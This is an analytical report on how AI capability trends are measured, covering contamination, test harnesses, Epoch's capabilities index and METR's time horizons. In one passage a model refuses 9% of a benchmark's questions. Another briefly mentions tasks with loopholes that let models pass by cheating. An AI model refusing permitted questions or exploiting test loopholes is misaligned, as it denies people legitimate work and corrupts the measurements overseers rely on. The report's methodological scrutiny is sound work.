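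Humanity's Last Exam was finalised at 2,500 questions in April 2025, after its organisers removed errors that the public had reported and questions whose answers were easy to find on the web. Models' scores stayed similar, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* page. In September 2026, the organisers released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually revised edition, replacing some of the easy questions with harder ones. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* page describes it as preparation for when models reach the "noise ceiling" of the original. Replacing easy questions lowers scores, so a trend line that moved from the original to HLE-Rolling without an adjustment would understate progress.

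### Contamination and training towards the test

One way to detect contamination is to prompt a model for details it could reproduce only if the benchmark was in its training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns per task and could change its approach between turns. Another model judged how much specific information the answers revealed and, in the worst cases, checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. Each of the three models could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash could do this from a task's ID alone.

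Faulty tasks provide another way to detect contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named *edit_only* that the description did not mention. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had introduced this parameter in about version 4.1.

A third approach is to keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the public and private sets. A model that does much better on the public questions has probably memorised some of them, so Phan and colleagues held back a private set. Patterns in published scores can also suggest memorisation, as in Zhu's audit of the anchor benchmarks behind the AI price index.

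None of these methods directly measures the effect on a trend. A model that can recite a solution might have solved the task anyway, and seeing a solution may have helped a model that fails to recite it.

Suppose a model has memorised the solutions to a share e of the tasks, and would solve a share p of all tasks, memorised or not, by its own ability. If memorisation has nothing to do with difficulty, its score is p + e(1 − p). Let true ability rise from 50% to 70%:

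| Share of tasks memorised | Earlier score | Later score | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| 10% in both years | 55% | 73% | 18 points |
| 10%, then 30% | 55% | 79% | 24 points |

Constant exposure slightly flattens the trend, because the later model could have solved more of the memorised tasks anyway. Exposure makes the trend steeper only if it grows fast enough. In this example, the share of memorised tasks would have to rise from 10% to about 17% just for the measured gain to match the true gain of 20 points.

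Esposito and Zhang argue that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear in training data. If so, contamination raises scores less than this example suggests, because capable models would solve most of the easy questions anyway.

Exposure to a benchmark's questions probably grows after its release, because later models train on later copies of the web, which contain more discussion of the questions. But the growth can stop once most of the material is in every developer's training data. The repairs in SWE-bench Verified were public before the benchmark existed, so even the first models tested may have seen them.

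OpenAI concludes that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark during training. Its evidence that models were exposed is stronger than its evidence that exposure has grown. The three models it questioned date from about the same time, and it does not report how many of the near-impossible tasks earlier models had solved.

Without that number, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% could reflect rapid progress or none. The earlier calculation, in which failures on sound tasks fell by more than two-thirds, assumed that models solved none of the flawed tasks. If the model with 80.9% had instead solved 31 flawed tasks from memory, as many as GPT-5.2 did, and the model with 74.9% had solved none, both would have solved between 89% and 90% of the sound tasks. There would then have been no real progress in those six months.

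Developers can also train a model for a test without having its questions, by using similar material. Epoch AI warns that many models have had extra training on mathematics that may overlap with MATH Level 5, a set of competition problems. A private test set stops a model from memorising answers, but it neither prevents nor reveals practice on the format, because the private questions have the same format as the public ones. How far this distorts the trend depends on whether the practice carries over to other work. A model that learns algebra from competition problems has really improved, whereas one that learns only how a benchmark's questions are phrased scores higher without getting better at anything else.

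### Test conditions

An evaluator runs a benchmark through a test harness, which is the software, prompts, tools and limits within which the model works. The score depends on both the model and the harness, and published scores often lack the detail needed to separate their effects.

The harness, the software that operates the model, matters little on simple tests but more on complex ones. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* tried different prompts and settings with one model on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and the differences were not statistically significant. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to explore and edit a program over many steps, changing the harness made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

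Harnesses have improved along with models. If every model runs in the best harness of its day, the trend combines the progress of both. That may be the right quantity for a customer who buys the model and its software together, but it overestimates progress in models alone. For example, if two models released a year apart differ by 10 points in the same harness, and a better harness adds another 10 points to the newer one, the measured gain is 20 points, twice the gain from the model.

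Using the same harness for every model can also distort the trend. Epoch finds that the choice of harness matters most for weaker models, so a helpful harness may raise old models' scores more than new models' and flatten the trend. A crude harness may make the gap between old and new models too large.

In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the harness, computing environments and token limits that it used for SWE-bench Verified, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that scores improved significantly. Epoch retested key models and left the older results out of its default graph. If Epoch had put new models' results next to results from before the upgrade, the upgrade would have looked like a sudden advance in AI. METR faced the same problem when it changed the harness for its time-horizon tests.

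The computing resources available to a model can affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six resource allowances. The score was 6 percentage points higher with the most generous allowance than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended amount, extra resources mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, they let the model succeed with approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, five times the memory added only 1.5 points. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the models were tested under the same conditions. A difference of that size matters less for a trend over several years, unless evaluators keep increasing the resources.

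Some problems with test conditions lower the scores of the newest models in particular. Many independent evaluators run open models through outside hosting companies, and Epoch found that these companies served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Some hosts returned errors or cut answers short. Hosts usually fix such bugs over time, so a score from a model's first weeks may be too low, and the latest points on a trend line are the most likely to be affected.

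Safety restrictions can have a similar effect. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam and scored 53%. If each refusal counted as a failure, the model answered 58% of the remaining questions correctly. Refusals should probably count as failures in a measure of what the model will do for a customer, but they are missing data in a measure of what it is able to do. If developers tighten restrictions over time, the trends in the two measures will diverge.

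### Scores that developers report themselves

Developers benefit from high scores and choose the conditions for their own tests. To see whether this inflates results, Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond scores of eight leading models, each from a different developer, with its own measurements.

| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
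| Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Six of the eight published scores are higher than Epoch's, but the average difference is 0.7 points, and Epoch's standard errors are 2 to 3 points per model. Excluding the Mistral Large score, which came from an outside evaluator and which the company endorsed, raises the average to 1.1 points. The published scores on this test may therefore be about a point too high, but the data rule out a large general exaggeration.

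Some discrepancies are larger. Anthropic reported that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI measured 55%, give or take 3 points, over 16 runs. Epoch believes the settings differed but could not establish how.

GPQA Diamond is also an easy case for self-reporting, because it leaves evaluators few choices about how to run it. Self-reported scores are more likely to mislead on tests where models use tools, because the harness affects those scores more. Even a consistent exaggeration would bend a trend if an analyst used independent scores for old models and self-reported scores for new ones.

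### The direction of each bias

Choosing questions that current models fail tends to make a benchmark's early trend too steep, while wrong answer keys and saturation tend to make its late trend too flat. A slowdown on a single old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that AI progress has slowed, and a rapid rise on a new one is weak evidence that it has accelerated.

| Fault | Effect on the measured slope | When it is strongest |
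|---|---|---|
| Saturation | Too flat in raw scores; mainly uncertain on a capability scale | Near the ceiling |
| Wrong answer keys | Too flat, with a false plateau | Near the lowered ceiling |
| Selection against current models | Too steep | Soon after release |
| Contamination | Too steep if exposure grows fast enough; slightly too flat if it is constant | While solutions are spreading into training data |
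| Better harnesses for newer models | Too steep | On tasks with tools and many steps |
| Hosting errors and refusals | Too flat | Among the newest models |
| Self-reported scores | Too steep if exaggeration grows | Where developers choose the harness |

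## How are many benchmarks joined into one long trend?

Students who sit different exams can still get comparable marks if someone works out how hard each exam was. Item response theory does this by estimating the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the test-takers together, from the scores alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula behind the ECI:

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b]), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

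C_m is the capability of model m, which Epoch publishes as its ECI score, and D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it, and the slope α_b sets how sharply scores change around that point. This is the same logistic curve as for a single task, but Epoch applies it to whole benchmarks, so the slope mostly reflects how much the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, models start solving most of them at about the same capability, and the curve is steep.

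Epoch illustrates the slope with WeirdML and ARC-AGI (a set of abstract visual puzzles), two benchmarks with the same difficulty of 145.4 points.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

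With capability growing 14 points a year, the best models would take about eleven months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Someone who saw only the raw scores would think AI was improving much faster at puzzles than at WeirdML's programming tasks, even though the formula produces both curves from the same growth in capability.

### Linking old tests to new ones

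Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test. Model B scores 80% on the old test and 20% on a new one, and model C scores 50% on the new one. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, B is 14 points above A, because the log-odds of 80% is 1.39, which divided by 0.1 is 13.9. By the same calculation, the new test's difficulty is 14 points above B's capability. C's capability equals that difficulty, so C is 28 points above A, although A and C have never taken the same test.

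That comparison relies entirely on B. If B had seen some of the old test's answers and would have scored 73% without them, its true lead over A would be 10 points. The fit would then place B 4 points too high relative to A. As a result, it would also place the new test, C and every later model that takes only the new test 4 points too high.

A chained price index has the same weakness. Statisticians build one by multiplying last year's level by this year's price change, so a 2% error in one year's change leaves every later level 2% off. The effect of several such errors depends on whether they cancel. If four links between tests each have an independent random error of about 2 points, the typical total error is 4 points. If all four errors are 2 points in the same direction, the total is 8, which shifts the trend by 2 points a year over four years. Contamination of anchor benchmarks tends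 to produce errors in the same direction, and removing suspect anchors had a large effect on some of Zhu's price estimates.

In practice many models link each pair of tests, so one bad score does much less harm than in the example. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about seven scores per model and a fifth of all possible combinations. Extra linking models reduce the effect of random errors, but they don't help if most of them have trained on the same leaked answers.

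A link is also imprecise if the models that form it score near the floor or the ceiling. Under Epoch's assumptions about noise, the typical error in capability implied by a single score is roughly

2σ_b / (α_b √(μ(1 − μ))),

where μ is the expected score and σ_b is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. For a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI with noise of 5 percentage points, this is about 1 point at a score of 50%, 2 points at 95% and 5 points at 99%. The best links therefore come from models that do moderately well on both tests, and such models may exist only briefly if the old test saturates just as the new one becomes feasible. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have yet done well on them.

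Old tests are still useful after they saturate because they distinguish older models from each other. In a reply to a comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch's staff explained that the index includes many saturated tests, such as GSM8K, for this reason.

### What fixes the scale

The formula does not fix the scale's zero or unit. For example, doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch fixes both by setting two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one ECI point is a twentieth of the estimated gap between them.

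New data can therefore change the measured rate of progress even if the scores of the models on the trend line stay the same. If better evidence made the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 10% larger relative to all the other gaps, each point would represent more capability, and the trend of 14 points a year would become 12.7. The earlier trend of 6 points a year would become 5.5, so the ratio between the two trends would not change.

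The two reference models have no uncertainty by construction, and intervals for the others tend to widen with distance from them. In the September 2026 data, Epoch AI's 90% interval for GPT-5.1, which is close to the upper reference model, was 2.3 points wide. The interval was 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 and 18 points wide for LLaMA-7B, a small model from early 2023. The best models have since moved further from the reference models. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which is further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

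### Which scores enter the fit

The current index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch first rescales the scores so that random guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 62.5% becomes 50%. If a benchmark has a known error rate, Epoch also rescales the highest achievable score to 100%. It puts the error rate of the old FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 at 43%, so a score of 30% becomes 53%. This removes the false plateau caused by wrong answer keys, but only on audited benchmarks.

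Epoch includes a model only if it has at least four rescaled scores between 10% and 90%. The older rule required four scores of any size, so a model with four scores of 99% could have qualified. Once a model qualifies, Epoch uses all its scores, including those outside that range. Epoch leaves out models released before 2023 because they have too few scores.

Fourteen of the 59 benchmarks, most of them old, rely on scores that developers reported themselves. If every developer exaggerated equally on one of these tests, the test would look easier than it is, but the estimated gaps between models would stay mostly the same. Selective reporting is a bigger problem, because a developer can publish only the tests on which its model did well. Epoch AI accepts that this could bias the index, and offsets it by running its own tests and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish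 both good and bad scores. This works better for recent models than for those from 2023, whose scores come more often from the old tests.

### The first estimate and its robustness checks

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula by least squares, which finds the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the observed ones. They added a small penalty on large values to keep the fit stable. Their scale differed from the ECI's because they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On that scale, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

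To give the unit a more familiar meaning, they related it to METR's time horizons:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

An increase of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by e^(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, which is a doubling roughly every four months (five months in the paper's main text). Ho and colleagues fitted this relationship on about 60% of the models that had both measures and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the test models, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data.

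The agreement is encouraging, but two measures that both rise steadily will correlate strongly even if they have little else in common. The published ECI also no longer allows a clean repeat of the comparison, because METR's time horizons are now one of its 59 benchmarks.

The paper varied the data to see how much the rate changed:

| Data | Growth in units a year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models from 2023 onwards | 0.55 | 0.45–0.67 |
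| 100 random subsets of the benchmarks | 0.54 (median) | 0.43–0.64 |
| Earlier models included | 0.42 | 0.37–0.46 |

The estimated rate depends more on the period chosen than on which benchmarks are in the sample. Including the earlier models lowers the rate by about a quarter and lengthens the implied doubling time of the horizon from 4.1 to 5.4 months. Part of the difference may be real, since progress appears to have sped up in 2024 in the same data, and part may come from the small number of early scores.

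Ho and colleagues say that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. Random subsets will usually lean the same way, so they are a weaker test than they look.

They also checked whether developers were inflating the trend by training models for particular tests. Models came out 0.12 units higher on benchmarks for which leading developers had published results than on those they had never reported. That is about two and a half months of progress at the main rate, and random splits of the benchmarks produced differences of this size fairly often. This suggests that the total effect up to late 2025 was small, but the check compares average levels, so it cannot rule out a bias that is growing.

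### The change to a Bayesian model

Epoch announced a new Bayesian method for fitting the ECI on 4 November 2026. It starts with a range of possible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, then weights each combination by how well it fits the benchmark scores. A model's published ECI score is the average of its resulting distribution, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The starting assumptions about capability are very loose and don't include release dates, developers or computing power, so the upward trend comes from the benchmark scores.

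Álvarez and Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, say that a Bayesian fit gives better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between AI models. Direct comparisons are useful because errors in two models' scores are often related. If both models took the same misjudged benchmark, both estimates may be too high while the gap between them is right, and two overlapping intervals cannot show this. With a Bayesian fit, an analyst can draw thousands of plausible sets of values and count how often one model beats the other.

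The new model also gives each benchmark its own noise level, so an erratic benchmark has less influence than a consistent one. It treats scores near 0% or 100% as less noisy than scores in the middle.

The probability distribution Epoch uses cannot produce scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch changes them to 0.1% and 99.9% before fitting. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects to the influence of this choice. It could matter because, on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope, a score of 99.9% matches a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% matches one 22 points above. A model's other scores limit the effect, and Epoch requires four scores between 10% and 90%. The choice is most likely to affect the strongest models, which have the most 100% scores and determine the end of the trend line.

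It is also unsafe to subtract scores from before the change from scores after it. Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points in the September data, and *The Epoch Brief* gave 174 points to Claude Fable 5.2 a week after Epoch announced the new method. Part of the 11.5-point difference may come from revised scoring. A fair comparison needs scores for both models from the same fit.

### One capability or several?

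The formula gives each model a single capability, so it predicts that any two models will rank in the same order on every benchmark, but actual rankings differ between benchmarks. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, which asks models to work out where a photograph was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

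Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for such patterns in nearly the same data, in an analysis that Ho and colleagues summarise. He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component was close to general capability. Burnham called the second "Claudiness" because it combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Together the two components explained most of the variation.

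In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied the same technique to models from different periods. Across 19 models with scores on five well-known benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variation, compared with typically 40–60% for cognitive tests in people. On four of the benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024 to 80% for the next six months, and then to 64% once reasoning models arrived.

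There is very little evidence for the "fall" in the title. The last period contains four models, as Krakauer acknowledges. Models released close together also differ less in overall ability, which by itself lowers the first component's share. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time and kept the earlier ones, the share stayed above 90%.

Removing the time trend from each benchmark lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77%. This suggests that benchmark scores move together partly because newer models are better at nearly everything. A single number is therefore much better for comparing models released three years apart than for comparing this month's leading models.

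New tests can still distort a long trend if they measure different skills from the old ones. Suppose model B has a level of 140 in factual knowledge and 130 in programming. It scores 50% on an old knowledge test and 50% on a new programming test, so the fit gives both tests a difficulty of 140, although the programming test should be at 130. Model C has a level of 140 in both skills. If C takes only the new test, the fit places it 10 points above that test, at 150. The measured gain in general capability from B to C is then 10 points, although the average of the two skills rose by only 5.

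Something like this may have happened as developers and test designers both turned to reasoning and agentic work. The ECI requires several scores per model, and these often cover more than one skill, which limits the error but cannot remove it.

Statisticians can estimate several abilities for each model instead of one. One Bayesian extension of the ECI, made outside Epoch, uses four, which correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a separate weight for each ability. This extension predicts scores better than a single scale does, but the data are too sparse to identify the four abilities without further assumptions. One assumption is that a new release in a model family will probably be better than the last. This is sensible for describing a model with few scores but unhelpful for measuring the rate of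 progress, because it builds some progress into the estimate.

Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test and presents it as a measure of broad capability, on which a highly specialised model may do badly. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the separate indices for particular fields mostly keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimate each model's capability from its scores in that field. The link between old and new mathematics tests therefore still comes from the general fit, and any error in that link carries over to the mathematics index.

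Even a general index depends on how its makers divide up the tests. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight in their fit, even though the questions and answers stayed the same. They would prefer to use results for individual questions, but these are not available for many benchmarks.

### Does the logistic curve create the distances?

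Lewis argues that modelling assumptions determine the distances between ECI scores, and compares the scores to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Epoch claims only that the scale is even in theory, and warns that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI scores.

The choice of curve matters mainly for scores near the floor or ceiling. A logistic curve and a straight line with the same slope at 50% give almost the same distance between scores of 50% and 60%, but the straight line makes the distance between 50% and 88% about a quarter shorter. A model with several middling scores therefore gets much the same position on the scale under either curve, which is why overlapping benchmarks make the scale more robust than a single benchmark converted to log-odds.

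A harder problem is that one family of curves has to fit every benchmark. If half of a test's tasks are easy and half are very hard, scores rise to 50%, stall, and then rise again. A logistic curve has no stall in the middle, so the fit would underestimate progress during the stall. With dozens of benchmarks, such irregularities should partly cancel, unless newer benchmarks share a shape that older ones lack. That is plausible when designers discard every question that current models can answer.

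Ho and colleagues' cut-off straight line fits the scores about as well as the logistic curve, so the scores cannot show which curve is right. A more relevant test would be whether the annual rate and the acceleration stay similar when the trend is computed under several curves, but the paper does not report one.

### Best settings and sparse scores

Many models have several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning before an answer. For each benchmark, Epoch uses the model's highest score at any setting to capture the upper end of what it can do. An earlier version of the index scored each setting separately, and some models' positions on the index have changed a good deal since then.

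| Model | Earlier version, by setting | September 2026, one score per model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 138.1 without extended thinking, 142.5 with it | 146.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 138.6 without extended thinking, 140.6 with it | 144.4 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 146.2 | 145.8 |

Grok 4 led Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 3.4 points in Epoch AI's earlier version, and the two are now level. The 4.4 points that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained equal nearly four months of progress at the current rate. Epoch had also added benchmarks and scores, so the rule change is not the only cause. Epoch fits all the data jointly, so a model's score can change even if nobody retests it.

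Taking the highest score across a model's settings tends to overstate its performance. Suppose a model has four equally good settings, and each measured score has an independent random error of 2.5 percentage points. The highest of the four will be about 2.6 points too high on average. If newer models have more settings than older ones, this bias grows and makes the trend too steep. The best setting may also differ between benchmarks, in which case the ECI reflects a combination of settings that no customer would use for all their work.

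Sparse scores cause a similar problem at the frontier, because the trend line includes only models that beat every earlier one. A model whose score is too high by chance is more likely to set a record, and may then keep a better model off the line. If scores were equally uncertain for every generation, this would mostly raise the whole line. But the newest models tend to have the fewest scores at first, and the tests that can still tell them apart are the newest and least well calibrated, so the recent end of the line may be raised more than the rest.

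Some recent estimates are very imprecise. The interval for Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, runs from 140.5 to 157.8, which is more than a year of progress at 14 points a year. Ho and colleagues found that including models with fewer scores produced more outliers but similar overall results. So a few poorly measured models are unlikely to change the slope over several years, but they can easily change it over the last few months.

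## How far does the task-length trend depend on the tasks?

METR measures its time horizon in hours of human work, a more familiar unit than points on the ECI, which have no meaning outside the index. The trend comes from a single collection of tasks, so it depends on which tasks METR includes, how long it estimates they take people, and what curve it fits to the results.

### From task times to a horizon

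*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three sources. SWAA contains very short software tasks, HCAST contains a broader set of programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench contains a handful of long research problems. The reference points in The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* include training a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes, and training an image model that resists adversarial inputs, which takes around four hours.

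METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) explain in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

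Each AI model then attempts each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR fits a separate logistic curve to each model's results:

p = σ(β[ln h − ln t])

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI formula, t is the length of the task and p is the model's chance of success. The curve passes through 50% when t equals h, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for the length at which the model succeeds with probability q gives

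horizon at q = h(1/q − 1)^(1/β),

which for 80% is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of three hours if β is 1, but only about 71 minutes if β is 0.6.

A model may always succeed on some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and always fail on others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR. The horizon also doesn't measure how long the model takes or how much its attempts cost.

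### The January 2026 revision

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. Most of the removed or altered tasks had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass by cheating. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

| | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Doubling time, 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
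| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The change since 2023 is larger than it may look. The horizon grows 4.6-fold a year with a doubling time of 165 days and 6.9-fold with one of 131 days.

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting the models, so the first three points on the line are identical in both versions.

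Two models show where the change since 2023 came from:

| | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Growth over 877 days | 26-fold | 61-fold |
| Doublings | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| Days per doubling | 188 | 148 |

The revision made progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 look faster by adding about 1.26 doublings between them. Half of that increase came from a higher estimate for GPT-5 and half from a lower estimate for GPT-4, which was nearly three years old by then.

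METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It points out that the new estimate of 131 days is within the original 95% interval of 129 to 211 days, but that this is less reassuring than it sounds. The interval describes how much the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, but 155 of the 228 tasks came from the old suite, 102 of them unaltered. Changing only some of the tasks moved the estimate nearly to the bottom of the interval.

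METR changed its test harness at the same time, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, and GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes when METR switched to Inspect. On the revised tasks, the two harnesses gave almost the same horizons for the three models that METR ran in both. The change of harness cannot explain GPT-4's fall from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, because METR ran that model on the revised tasks in Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

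A revision of this kind can only cover models that are still available. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some of the others had been withdrawn.

### Choices that move only the newest models

In a March 2026 note, METR tests how much the estimates depend on the analysis. Most of the examples use Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes.

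The note begins with a mistake in METR's fitting procedure. Until 3 March 2026, the procedure penalised steep slopes (regularisation), which made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so a shallower curve that still matches its results crosses 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the tasks, so its curve crosses 50% at a shorter length. The penalty therefore made the trend over time too steep. Removing it cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

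Because of the fitted curve's shape, a model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. When METR counted all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes as successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves the 50% crossing to longer tasks.

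METR tried about a dozen alternatives to its standard method, including a curve that never rises above 99.5% and several with no fixed shape. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. The one that best predicted results on task families left out of the fit gives every model the same slope. This simpler curve puts Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours, compared with the headline figure of 12 hours from the standard method. Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better than the standard method on 11 of their 12 measures of accuracy.

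Errors in the human times are harder to deal with. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest listed times are therefore more likely to be too high than too low, because an overestimate can move a task to the top of the list.

METR tried two corrections. One caps every task at eight hours, which lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%. The other, SIMEX, adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how much the horizons change, and extrapolates back to what they would be with no noise. It puts Opus 4.6's horizon at 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

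Dropping the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite and which a model might have seen in training, caused the largest single change. It reduced Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four RE-Bench tasks account for nearly all of the difference. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, where Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign of memorisation. METR suspects that the result just shows how much a few tasks can matter, which would still make the estimate imprecise.

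| Choice | Effect on 50% horizons of the newest models | Effect on older models |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting the slope penalty | Down by up to 20% | Smaller |
| Other curve shapes | Down by up to 35% | Generally smaller |
| Capping tasks at 8 hours | Down 10–15% | Smaller |
| Correcting for noisy task lengths | Down about 36% for Opus 4.6, very uncertain | Little before Opus 4.5 |
| Private tasks only | Down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Mostly within 5–10%, in either direction |

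Each of these choices flattens the trend line by lowering its right-hand end while leaving the rest roughly where it was. The effects overlap, so they do not simply add up. Applying the noise correction and using only private tasks gives an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6.

The four tasks barely affect the three-year trend, but they can determine whether the latest model looks like a sharp acceleration. From GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, to Opus 4.6, at 12 hours, the horizon doubled about every 138 days. If Opus 4.6 is at 7 hours 11 minutes instead, it doubled about every 153 days. Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about five hours. The doubling time between those two models is about two months if Opus 4.6 is at 12 hours, and about five months if it is at 7 hours 11 minutes.

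### Where the suite runs out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even the revised suite as nearly saturated. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought her forecasts were far too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That estimate had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

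Claude Mythos Preview then exceeded the upper limit of the scale. METR put the model's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. That interval spans 2.7 doublings, or about a year of progress at the rate since 2023.

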